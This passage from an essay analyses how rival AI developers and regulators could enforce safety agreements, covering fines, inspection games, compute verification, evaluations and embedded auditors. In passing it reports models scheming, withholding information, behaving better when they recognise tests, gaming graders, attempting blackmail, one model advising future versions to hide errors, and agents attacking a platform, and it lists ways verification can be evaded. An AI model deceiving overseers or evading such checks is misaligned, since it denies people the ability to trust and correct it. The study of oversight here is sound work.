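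A regulator without enough staff may lose this advantage. Suppose it finds half of all lone breaches but has time to investigate only one developer when both breach. Each then faces a 25 percent chance of discovery. With a fine of 6, a lone violator faces an expected fine of 3, well above the threshold of 1. When both breach, each faces an expected fine of only 1.5, below the threshold of 2, so mutual breach remains an equilibrium.

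Developers could get some of the effect of regulation by leaving deposits with a third party, which would keep the deposit of any developer that broke the rule, even if all of them did. But the third party would have to decide who had broken the rule, so the agreement would not be self-enforcing in the strict sense.

### False accusations and the range of workable fines

Tests can also be wrong about a developer that complied. Let f be the probability that the enforcer fines such a developer by mistake. Compliance is then worth R − fF if the rival complies and S − fF if it breaches. Deterring a lone breach requires R − fF to be greater than T − dF, or

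(d − f)F > T − R.

In the running example, (d − f)F has to exceed 1.

A fine can also be too large. If no agreement forms when a developer refuses to join, that developer gets P by staying out and will join only if R − fF is greater than P. So fF must be below R − P, which is 2 in the running example. With d = 0.5 and f = 0.05, any fine between about 2.2 and 40 satisfies both conditions. To make compliance dominant as well, (d − f)F must exceed P − S = 2, so the fine must be above about 4.4.

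The workable range shrinks quickly as the tests get worse. All the rows below assume d = 0.5.

| False accusation rate (f) | Fine that deters a lone breach | Fine that makes compliance dominant | Fine at which developers refuse to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Above 2.2 | Above 4.4 | 40 or more |
| 0.2 | Above 3.3 | Above 6.7 | 10 or more |
| 0.3 | Above 5 | Above 10 | 6.7 or more |
| 0.4 | Above 10 | Above 20 | 5 or more |

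At f = 0.3, a fine of 6 would deter a lone breach, but no fine that developers would accept makes compliance dominant. At f = 0.4, no acceptable fine deters any breach. With these payoffs, an acceptable fine can deter a lone breach only if f is less than two thirds of d, and can make compliance dominant only if f is less than half of d.

Even within the range, a larger fine reduces the value of mutual compliance more. At f = 0.05, a fine of 5 reduces it by 0.25, while a fine of 30 reduces it by 1.5. Better detection strengthens deterrence without this loss. A good appeals process also helps, because it reduces the harm a false accusation does to an innocent developer without reducing the penalty for a real breach. A law can bind developers that would not have joined an agreement, but those that fear wrongful fines may still move abroad or leave the business.

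*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test whose data the inspected party may have manipulated. As with any such test, an inspector that accuses on weaker evidence catches more violators but also accuses more innocent parties. If accusing on weaker evidence raised d from 0.5 to 0.8 and f from 0.05 to 0.4, the workable fines would run only from 2.5 to 5, even though the inspector would catch more breaches. Raising d without raising f requires better evidence.

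Developers may also find ways to pass a test without making their systems any safer. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator that can see only how a system behaves on a limited set of test cases. Companies pay a fee to enter the market, and their test results determine how much they may charge. The regulator wants every company to expect a loss from entering if its system breaks the rule and a profit if it doesn't. Singh and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical condition about borderline cases, this is possible if and only if every random mixture of rule-breaking systems also breaks the rule.

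Suppose a rule requires an average score above 60 on each of two tests. One model scores 90 and 40, and another scores 40 and 90, so both fail. A company that sends each question to one of the two at random averages 65 on both tests and passes without improving either model. If the regulator rejects such results, it also shuts out an honest company whose single model averages 65 on both tests. Checklists with several requirements typically have this weakness. The proof treats each company's decision separately, so it doesn't cover a race, but a race would give companies more reason to look for such loopholes.

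### Whether the enforcer keeps checking

An enforcer also has its own incentives and may not keep d high enough to deter violations. In the standard inspection game, the inspector pays for each inspection and earns a reward for each violation it finds. If everyone complies, inspections waste money, so the inspector stops. People then gain by violating the rule, so they do. In the only equilibrium, the inspector chooses at random whether to inspect, and the other side chooses at random whether to comply.

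Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe the odd result that the size of the penalty does not affect how often developers breach the rule. The breach rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for finding a breach. Suppose an inspection costs 1, finding a breach is worth 5 to the inspector, and a breach is worth 1 to a developer. Developers then breach 20 percent of the time, whether the fine is 4 or 8. Doubling the fine only lowers the inspection rate, from 25 percent to 12.5 percent. If an inspection always finds a breach, dF is 1 in both cases, which leaves developers indifferent between breaching and complying.

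Ishikawa and Fontanari get a different result by simulating limited populations of inspectors and citizens who copy their more successful peers. Chance eventually leaves everyone in a population behaving alike, and high penalties make crime more likely to disappear. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime also suppress it, so the risk of widespread crime is greatest at moderate penalties. But if inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the penalty again makes no difference. There are only a few frontier developers, and they don't choose safety policies just by copying one another, so these simulations are weak grounds for relying on large fines.

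A more practical remedy is for the enforcer to commit to an inspection policy in advance. In one model that Avenhaus analyzes, an inspector that can decide each time whether to check cannot bring about full compliance, because false alarms make checking worse for it than not checking when nobody is cheating. If it always checks and credibly announces how strict its test will be, compliance becomes an equilibrium. A statute that fixed the number of inspections and their budget might provide this commitment. The number matters because developers may be able to keep track of how many inspections remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models this situation, with an inspector that has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period. If the inspector commits to its strategy, the inspected party obeys the law as long as any inspections remain.

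Such a commitment can be hard to keep up, because inspectors who succeed in deterring violations find few of them. Avenhaus recounts that in 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. But Avenhaus points out that if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and the fines would bring in nothing.

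The same problem affects private auditors of AI systems. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a system in which AI companies must use private regulators that a government pays. A thorough regulator spends 1 unit more than a careless one and, in the main example, catches 60 percent of unsafe companies, while the careless one catches none. Companies see how thorough their regulator is before they decide how safely to work.

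Suppose the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, which Bova and colleagues call a bounty incentive. Companies with a thorough regulator behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses the 1 it spent on being thorough. Regulators then stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners. Under what they call vigilant incentives, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from those that miss an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a thorough regulator whose companies are safe makes 0.2, while a careless one whose companies are unsafe makes nothing. In this example, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough.

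Vigilant incentives do not always work in the simulations. After a period of safe behavior, some regulators become complacent and unsafe development returns. The government also has to find out which unsafe companies a regulator missed, so it needs some ability to monitor companies itself.

### Rules that apply to the wrong company

A penalty can fail even when everyone follows the rule. Developers of general-purpose AI models often sell them to specialists, such as hospitals or law firms, that adapt them for particular uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models the effects of a regulator setting a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, or both. In the model, the developer first chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist then adds to both and sells the product, and the two share the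 revenue.

In the simplest example, each party gets half the revenue, each unit of safety adds 1 to that revenue, and adding safety costs the square of the amount added. Without a rule, each party adds 0.25, so the final product has a safety level of 0.5. The developer gets 0.25 in revenue from safety and spends 0.0625 on it, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist to bring the final product's safety up to 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 the market already provided. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist has to do all of it, and the developer still collects half the revenue, or 0.2. This is more than the 0.1875 the developer earned without the rule, so it stops doing safety work. The specialist does just enough to meet the rule, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety in the same way. A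 minimum somewhat above 0.5 makes the product safer than it would have been without a rule.

In this model, a minimum safety level can backfire only if it applies to the specialist, either alone or along with the general-purpose developer, and is no higher than what the market would have delivered without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum for the specialist will backfire whenever costs have the quadratic form used here and both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule. This covers most cases except those in which work on safety makes work on performance much more expensive.

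Well-chosen minimums for both companies can make both better off. If the developer must reach 0.3 and the final product 0.6, each company makes 0.21 from safety instead of 0.1875. Neither would do the extra work alone, because half of the resulting revenue would go to the other, but under the rule each can rely on the other to do its share. Here the rule solves a prisoner's dilemma between a supplier and its customer rather than between rivals. The model has only one general-purpose developer, so it does not show whether competition among several would weaken or strengthen the backfiring effect.

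### Penalties where speed does no harm

A penalty can also make developers comply with a rule that is not worth keeping. In the deadlock from the first table of games (R = 2, T = 5, S = 0, P = 4), an expected fine above 4 makes compliance dominant, and each developer ends up with 2 instead of 4. That loss may be worthwhile if fast development endangers other people, but otherwise the fine only destroys value.

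Han and colleagues found this kind of over-regulation in their simulated race, where the penalty for unsafe work is a loss of speed and a developer that punishes a rival may have to slow down too. When punishment slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it made safe development common even in much of the low-risk region where developers would have earned more by moving fast. Punishment by an outside institution had the same effect.

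Voluntary commitments largely avoided the problem. In this version, penalties apply only to developers that break a promise to work safely, and the promise takes effect only if both developers make it. At low risk, most developers declined to promise and worked fast. At intermediate risk, where safe work needs support, most made the promise, kept it and punished those that broke it. At high risk, most worked safely without a promise. Some developers still promised and then cheated when punishing a rival slowed the punisher as much as the rival.

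This works because developers that are willing to promise stop working safely if a rival refuses. The rival then gets P instead of T, so its choice is between P and the R it would get from mutual compliance. It does better to join in the running example, where P is 2 and R is 4, but stays out in the deadlock, where P is 4 and R is 2. Mutual refusal can still persist because a developer gains nothing by being the only one willing to promise, though it also loses little by offering.

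But developers making this choice consider only their own payoffs. If fast development is profitable for both and dangerous to the public, they will decline to promise, and a voluntary system will not constrain them. Compulsory rules can constrain them, but sometimes also slow harmless work. Bova and colleagues face the same trade-off in deciding how much to pay auditors. They recommend modest payments in general, to limit over-regulation, and more generous ones where AI systems could do great harm to outsiders.

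## What can be checked: compute reports, evaluations and training rules

The maximum detection probability d depends on what a rule requires of developers. Outsiders can count chips more easily than they can judge how a model will behave, and reconstructing how engineers trained it is harder still. But the number of chips a developer owns is only loosely related to how safe its models are, so the easiest rule to check isn't necessarily the most useful.

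### Compute reports

A compute rule requires a developer to declare its AI chips, the data centers that house them and the large jobs that run on them. It may also limit the number of operations used to train one model. A developer could break the rule by leaving chips out of its report, understating the size of a training run, or splitting a run into parts that each look small.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into two tasks. Checkers must confirm that the declared chips did what the developer reported and that the developer has no undeclared chips. A developer that wants to cheat will choose whichever route is less likely to be caught. If checkers would catch 90 percent of breaches on declared chips but only 50 percent of those on hidden chips, then d, the chance of detection, is 50 percent.

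*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. These inspections require permission to enter but no new technology. Chips could also prove their location remotely by answering signals from servers around the world, since a fast reply means the chip must be close to the server. However, each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and a developer may be able to train a model across many small data centers instead of one large one.

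Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way to check how chips are used, which counting them does not show. The developer keeps a register of its jobs, and checkers confirm that the register is accurate. The developer then shows that the chip time not used by those jobs is too little for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If checkers can confirm jobs that used 6.5 million, 0.7 million remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needs 5 million chip-hours would not fit in that gap. But eight such data centers would together have 5.6 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for the run if the developer can spread it across all eight.

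A checker can use a power meter to see that chips are busy, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell from power use alone what kind of job is running, especially if a government is trying to disguise it. A stronger method, for which they cite a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, is to repeat part of the job. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. A checker then picks a stretch of training between two copies, reruns it and sees whether the result matches the later copy.

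With random sampling, this takes fairly little compute. If 5 percent of the stretches in a training record are false, a checker who repeats 20 randomly chosen stretches finds at least one false one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Repeating 60 raises this to about 95 percent. With a 64 percent chance of detection, any fine above about 1.6 would deter a lone breach in the running example.

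These figures assume that rerunning a falsely reported stretch of work always exposes the false report. Baker and colleagues list ensuring this as an unsolved problem, because a developer might design code and data to fool the check. The records also contain the model, so both sides would have to trust the computers the checker uses to rerun the work.

Inspectors could instead make forbidden training impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

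Most of these methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority needed years of research, although they thought engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring processor in under two years. Baker and colleagues, writing in July 2025 in a working paper without formal peer review, were hopeful about the long run. They describe six largely independent layers of checking:

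- security features built into chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The three layers that rely on people need little preparation, but it will probably be possible to evade the three that rely on hardware until researchers make substantial progress.

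Several weak layers of verification can together catch most breaches. If three layers each catch 30 percent of breaches independently, together they catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. In practice, a well-hidden site might escape all three for the same reason, which would lower the combined figure.

Both reviews assume the cheater is a government with large resources. A company under a domestic regulator would probably find it harder to hide a data center, because the regulator could demand its accounts, its electricity bills and its suppliers' sales records. So d for the same compute rule may be much higher between two American companies than between the United States and China.

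### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

Even accurate compute reports become less informative as algorithms improve. Suppose a rule limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A run at the limit then takes about 32,000 chips 90 days. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a developer can build an equally capable model in the same time with about 4,000 chips. It can truthfully report using only an eighth of the permitted operations.

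A regulator could lower the limit every year to keep up, but it would then have to watch much smaller groups of chips, which are easier to hide. The lower limit would also cover more universities and small companies whose work is harmless. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let groups of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor relatively small data centers too.

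The limit also covers only part of what makes a model capable. Developers improve models after initial training, and can get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer. Scher and Thiergart expect that international rules may eventually have to cover both.

### What a test result proves

An evaluation rule requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or behavior, and to delay its release or add safeguards if the results cross a set threshold. A developer could breach the rule by skipping a test, testing a different version from the one it releases, or not reporting a bad result.

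Outsiders have reasonable ways to find such breaches. Some chips have a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to confirm that the deployed model is the one that was tested, without revealing the model to the evaluator. But existing chips may not be secure enough against a hostile state. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that outside assessors can confirm a developer's own evaluations or add methods of their own. Confirmation can expose a false report, but an assessor who repeats a badly designed test will get results with the same flaw.

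Even when a test is known to have taken place, its result can be hard to interpret. A model that writes working attack code has shown that it can, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested without the right instructions, tools or amount of time. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists adequate elicitation, meaning a sufficient effort to draw out what a model can do, among the assumptions behind safety evaluations. Evaluations also assume that the evaluators have thought of all the important threats and that the test tasks are good substitutes for the real danger. The paper argues that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so regulators should make developers state and defend them.

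Developers usually try hard to get high test scores because these attract customers. But if a safety rule would delay the release of a model that scores high on a test of hacking ability, its developer has a reason to try less hard. An outside evaluator doesn't have this motive but may lack time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the nonprofit SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model for biological risks before its release, although, according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

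A good test result is harder to interpret when the model can recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment, run with the testing company Apollo Research, to reduce scheming, which means pretending to share the developer's aims while pursuing others. The researchers trained models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. After this training, the rate at which the model o3 withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But OpenAI cautioned that the models had also become more aware of their situation, including of being tested, and that this might have affected the results.

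Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never misbehaves when it recognizes a test. If it learns to recognize 90 percent of tests, its measured rate of misbehavior falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, though it behaves no better in real use. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1 percent more precisely.

This problem may be growing. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. A July 2026 study listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* found that when developers train their products with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, the models become more inclined to seek whatever they think their grader rewards. Developers may therefore see fewer faults because their models have become better at guessing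 what the grader rewards.

One way to check a test is to plant a fault in a model and see whether the test finds it, though this only covers faults that somebody has already thought of. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, argues that neither such exercises nor current tests of models' abilities strongly support companies' claims that their alignment tests are reliable.

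Evaluators are modest about how far their results apply. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in 2026 that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that uncertainty grows as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to several systems acting together. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, raises a similar concern about applying laboratory results to ordinary work, and cites a controlled trial in which AI tools made software developers slower when people had expected them to be faster.

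Alarming results need as much care as reassuring ones. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticized many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one well-known test, Anthropic's researchers closed off a model's other options until it attempted blackmail. Defenders reply that such tests show what a model can do in particular circumstances, even if they don't prove that it will do so in ordinary use. If a rule concerns behavior in ordinary use, penalizing a developer on that evidence alone would raise the false accusation rate f.

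In an older statement on its website, UK AISI said the science was too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe, but it still valued independent tests as a check on companies' claims. Conrad Stosz of the evaluation nonprofit Transluce told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has. Evaluations can establish that a developer ran a fair test and that the model did not show a particular fault in it. That may be enough for a rule that requires testing, but a rule that requires safe models needs stronger evidence.

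Rivals can also test each other without a third party, which would suit an agreement that is self-enforcing in the strict sense. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests on the other's public models and published the results in parallel. But a company that tests only public models learns nothing about the ones its rival is still training or using internally.

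### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access at a developer. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues that such assessors could study risks that depend on how a company uses and supervises its own models. Most earlier evaluators tested a model from outside, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argued the same month that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the one behind the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

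Apollo proposes that embedded evaluators assess specific claims and report publicly on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the claims that Apollo is testing in a four-month pilot at OpenAI:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
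- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Each claim needs different evidence, so one kind of record can make up for gaps in another. For example, if a model recognizes a test and behaves well, logs of its everyday work inside the company may still reveal a problem. But the claims also depend on each other. If models can hide their reasoning, logs and tests that show no problems are weaker evidence.

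Access alone does not make a report believable. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations set out five conditions:

- *Independence*: AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, do no other significant business with it, and do not make its pay depend on what it finds.
- *Several evaluators*: organizations with different expertise take part and can explain where they disagree.
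- *Publication*: evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
- *No retaliation*: evaluators have protection against lawsuits and loss of funding when their findings are unflattering.
- *Access*: evaluators can use the same systems and data as senior employees who do comparable work, and can speak with staff one-on-one.

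Publishing an evaluator's findings may matter most for an agreement among rivals, because a rival cannot respond to a breach it never hears about. Findings shared only with the company can still help it improve its safety work. Rivals are also more likely to believe an evaluator that is independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. A rival might reasonably discount a clean report from an evaluator in that position, even if the evaluator did careful work.

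GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. A checker who is always present can follow up on unusual findings, which a visitor with four days and a fixed list of tests can rarely do.

The Apollo pilot gives evaluators less than the Forum asks for. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because the information is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI redacts the evidence, readers would have to take some conclusions on trust. That makes it harder for rivals to judge for themselves whether there has been a breach, which they must be able to do for an agreement to be self-enforcing in the strict sense.

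### Rules about training

Some proposed rules would govern what a developer does during training. They might set a minimum share of computing power for safety research, limit how fast models become more capable, or ban certain training signals, meaning the rewards and examples a model learns from. For example, a rule might ban rewarding a model for keeping suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, since this could teach the model to hide its plans. OpenAI acknowledged that its results on scheming depend on being able to read and trust models' written reasoning.

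A larger training run needs more chips, electricity or time, so its size leaves physical traces. A banned signal in the reward may leave no such trace, because adding it might change only a few lines of code, and the same chips can run for the same number of hours at the same power. Repeating part of the run would confirm that the declared code produced the declared model, but someone would still have to read the code and understand what it rewards.

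A rule that sets a minimum share of computing power for safety research has to define what counts as safety research. Suppose the minimum is 20 percent, and a developer spends 8 percent of its computing power on detecting deception and 12 percent on making its models follow instructions more reliably. The second project also improves the product. The developer complies only if that project counts as safety research, which can't be determined from records of chip use. The parties would have to agree in advance on a list of qualifying work.

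A limit on the pace of progress depends on uncertain evaluations and on knowing about models the developer has not released. A company could release modest models while using a much stronger one for its own research, and it would have a reason to make that model look weaker than it is.

What Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment comes closest to a method for checking training conduct. Outsiders examine copies of the model from different stages of training, records of its attempts at tasks, the rewards it received, and the developer's training data and practice environments. They also examine how the developer responded to warning signs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that in the pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will see relevant code and data and records of rewards and reasoning, and will be able to question unfinished versions of models.

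Such records can reveal things that a test of the finished model might miss. UA.News reports that during training, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users.

Logs are useful only if they are complete and unaltered. A developer can make later changes detectable by filing a digital fingerprint of each log with an outsider as the run proceeds. Compute accounting can help show whether anything is missing, because an unlogged run would leave chip-hours unexplained. But accounting precise enough to rule out a large secret run can still miss a short final stage of training, which can change a model's behavior while using very little computing power. In the earlier example, the unexplained 0.7 million chip-hours would be enough for seven such stages if each took 100,000.

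People who worked on the run can fill some of these gaps. They may know why a team changed a reward, or that a warning led to no action. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, METR's proposed approach to investigating incidents combines interviews with a study of transcripts and the training conditions that might have encouraged the behavior.

The value of interviews depends on who may speak. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors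 can ask to speak with other employees. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Whistleblowers can report a violation without being interviewed. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If each participant has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a violation that involves 50 people has about a 64 percent chance of being reported, and one that involves five people has about a 10 percent chance. Building a secret data center takes many people, while changing a reward may take only a few, so whistleblowers are probably less effective against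 the breaches that are also hardest to see from outside. Legal protection would raise the chance that each person reports.

An agreement can also treat obstruction as a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors in nuclear nonproliferation can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation. They add that a rule can make the refusal itself a violation. A developer that withheld its logs would then face the penalty even if nobody knew what was in them. But developers have honest reasons to keep some information secret, so the rule would punish some that had otherwise complied unless the agreement specified what they may withhold.

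### Satisfying the measure and neglecting the aim

All three kinds of rule measure something other than safety itself, though some measures come closer than others.

| Rule | What checkers can verify | How soon | Main gap | Safety or a stand-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reports | Number and location of chips, size of declared runs | Chip counts at once, most technical methods after years of research | Hidden or scattered chips, better algorithms | A stand-in for capability, and so only indirectly for risk |
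| Evaluations | What a given model did in given tests | Now, though often in a rush | Abilities that testers fail to draw out, models that recognize tests | A closer stand-in, limited to the tested situations |
| Training rules | Rewards, data, saved copies of the model, responses to warnings | Pilots began in late 2026 | Missing records, breaches that need few people | A stand-in for careful development |

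One objection to such rules is that developers will satisfy the measure and neglect the aim. Ryan reports an example from Anthropic in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. If a test counts how often a model refuses to discuss suicide, a model that refuses every time gets an excellent score but fails every user who needs help. Similarly, a developer with better algorithms can stay within a compute limit and still train a more capable model.

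Larger penalties would not solve this. Suppose a developer in the running example can fake compliance by passing every check without doing the work behind it. If its rival really complies, the developer gets 4.8 by faking compliance, 4 by really complying, and 5 − dF by breaching openly. Any expected fine dF above 0.2 makes open breach worse than faking. But no fine makes real compliance the best choice, because a developer that passes every check is never fined. The rule works only if faking compliance becomes hard enough that its payoff falls below 4.

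Evaluators can make their tests harder to game by keeping the questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a safety test, AILuminate, whose administrators hold questions in reserve for rotation, and an arrangement in which Google cannot see an evaluator's questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that secrecy must protect the developer's system as well as the evaluator's tests.

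Pairing measures also helps. Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it agrees to harmful ones, so that a developer can't do well by making its model refuse everything. Embedded evaluators can do more if they are free to choose what to examine, because it is then harder for the developer to prepare only for what they will look at. METR, for example, is to set its own priorities within agreed limits when it assesses OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

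These remedies reduce the problem but don't remove it, and Baker and colleagues say that verifying a technical rule does not establish that the rule serves its purpose. But a rule can reduce the pressure to race even if it measures safety poorly. In the opening example, requiring both developers to wait four months between finishing a model and launching it would remove most of the temptation to skip the four-month tests, and a launch date is easy to check. The rule would not ensure that either developer used the time well, but a developer that did would not lose customers to the other as a result.

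## Repeated play and the delay before a breach is noticed

Developers with no common regulator have to respond to a breach themselves, for example by dropping their own restraint. Because frontier development goes on for years, a developer that commits a breach this month can lose its rival's cooperation from then on.

### How long a breach can go unnoticed

Suppose the two developers in the running example play their game every month, with no known end. Each values a payoff next month at δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means they comply until a breach is noticed and then breach forever. The threat to breach forever is credible because mutual breach is an equilibrium of the monthly game.

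If a breach comes to light after L months, the violator gets 5 a month until then and 2 a month afterwards. A developer that complies gets 4 every month. The first L months account for a share 1 − δᴸ of the total value of a steady monthly payoff, and the later months for the remaining δᴸ. Compliance is therefore at least as good as breach if

4 ≥ 5(1 − δᴸ) + 2δᴸ, which simplifies to δᴸ ≥ 1/3.

This condition holds for delays of up to 10 months at δ = 0.9 and up to 4 months at δ = 0.8. With other payoffs, the 1/3 becomes (T − R)/(T − P), the violator's monthly gain before discovery divided by the monthly drop in its payoff afterwards.

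Deterrence depends on the timing of checks as well as the average delay. If a breach is equally likely to be discovered each month, then at δ = 0.9 a monthly chance of about 5.6 percent is enough to deter it, even though the average breach would last 18 months. A developer that might be caught next month has a stronger reason to comply than one that knows it has 18 months. Surprise inspections can therefore deter breaches that a fixed schedule with the same average delay would not.

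Developers may also not believe a threat to punish forever, since both would gain by returning to compliance after a while. A temporary race can be enough to deter a breach. The table shows how long it must last at δ = 0.9 if both developers return to compliance afterwards.

| Months before the breach is noticed | Shortest race that deters it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month |
| 3 | 2 months |
| 6 | 6 months |
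| 9 | 15 months |
| 10 | 26 months |
| 11 or more | No length is enough |

### The folk theorem

This calculation illustrates a general result called the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for almost any pattern of play that gives each player a higher average payoff than it could guarantee itself alone. In the running example, a developer can guarantee itself 2 by always breaching, so patient developers can sustain mutual compliance, which gives each of them 4.

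They can also sustain much less equal arrangements. If A breaches alone one month in four and both comply in the other three, A averages 4.25 and B averages 3. B would still prefer this to a permanent race. Mutual breach every month is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that developers could enforce a rule on each other, but not that they will settle on it or that it will be fair.

In its basic form, the folk theorem for repeated games assumes that players value the future highly, cannot foresee a last round, and see what the others did. AI development may violate all three assumptions.

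### When a breakthrough ends the game

The main objection to relying on repeated play is that a decisive breakthrough could end the game. A developer that secretly builds a system powerful enough to dominate its rivals has no reason to fear that they will resume the race.

The problem is worst if developers know when the breakthrough will come. Suppose it will come in month 24 and a breach takes six months to notice. Nobody can punish a breach that starts in the last six months, so both developers will breach from month 19. Since cooperation will end then anyway, the threat of ending it does not deter breaches in the previous six months. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first month. In a prisoner's dilemma, a known end date therefore removes the reason to comply at any point. An assurance game does not have this problem, because complying in the last month is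 still the best response to a rival that complies.

If nobody knows when a breakthrough will end the game, the chance of one lowers the discount factor δ, just as impatience does. A company that discounts money at 10 percent a year has a monthly δ of about 0.992 and would comply even if a breach took 11 years to notice. If there is also a 10 percent chance each month that the game ends, δ falls to about 0.89, and the company would comply only if a breach were noticed within 9 months. These figures assume that a breach doesn't affect who makes the breakthrough, and the objection is much stronger if it does.

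The repeated version of the RAND model includes that possibility. In each round, Abraham and colleagues have two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game. Otherwise, with probability p, they collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress and play again. Each country's interim return is C if both choose baseline and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E.

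If countries must choose one policy and keep it until AGI arrives, mutual baseline development is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

In the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma (A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3, c = 1), the second bracket equals 0.6. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent per round, C must exceed F by about 0.07, which means a country that accelerates alone must earn slightly less in the meantime than it would under mutual restraint. That seems unlikely if acceleration also brings better products sooner.

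Cooperation is easier to sustain if countries can respond to each other. With a grim trigger, and a breach that comes to light after one round, the condition is

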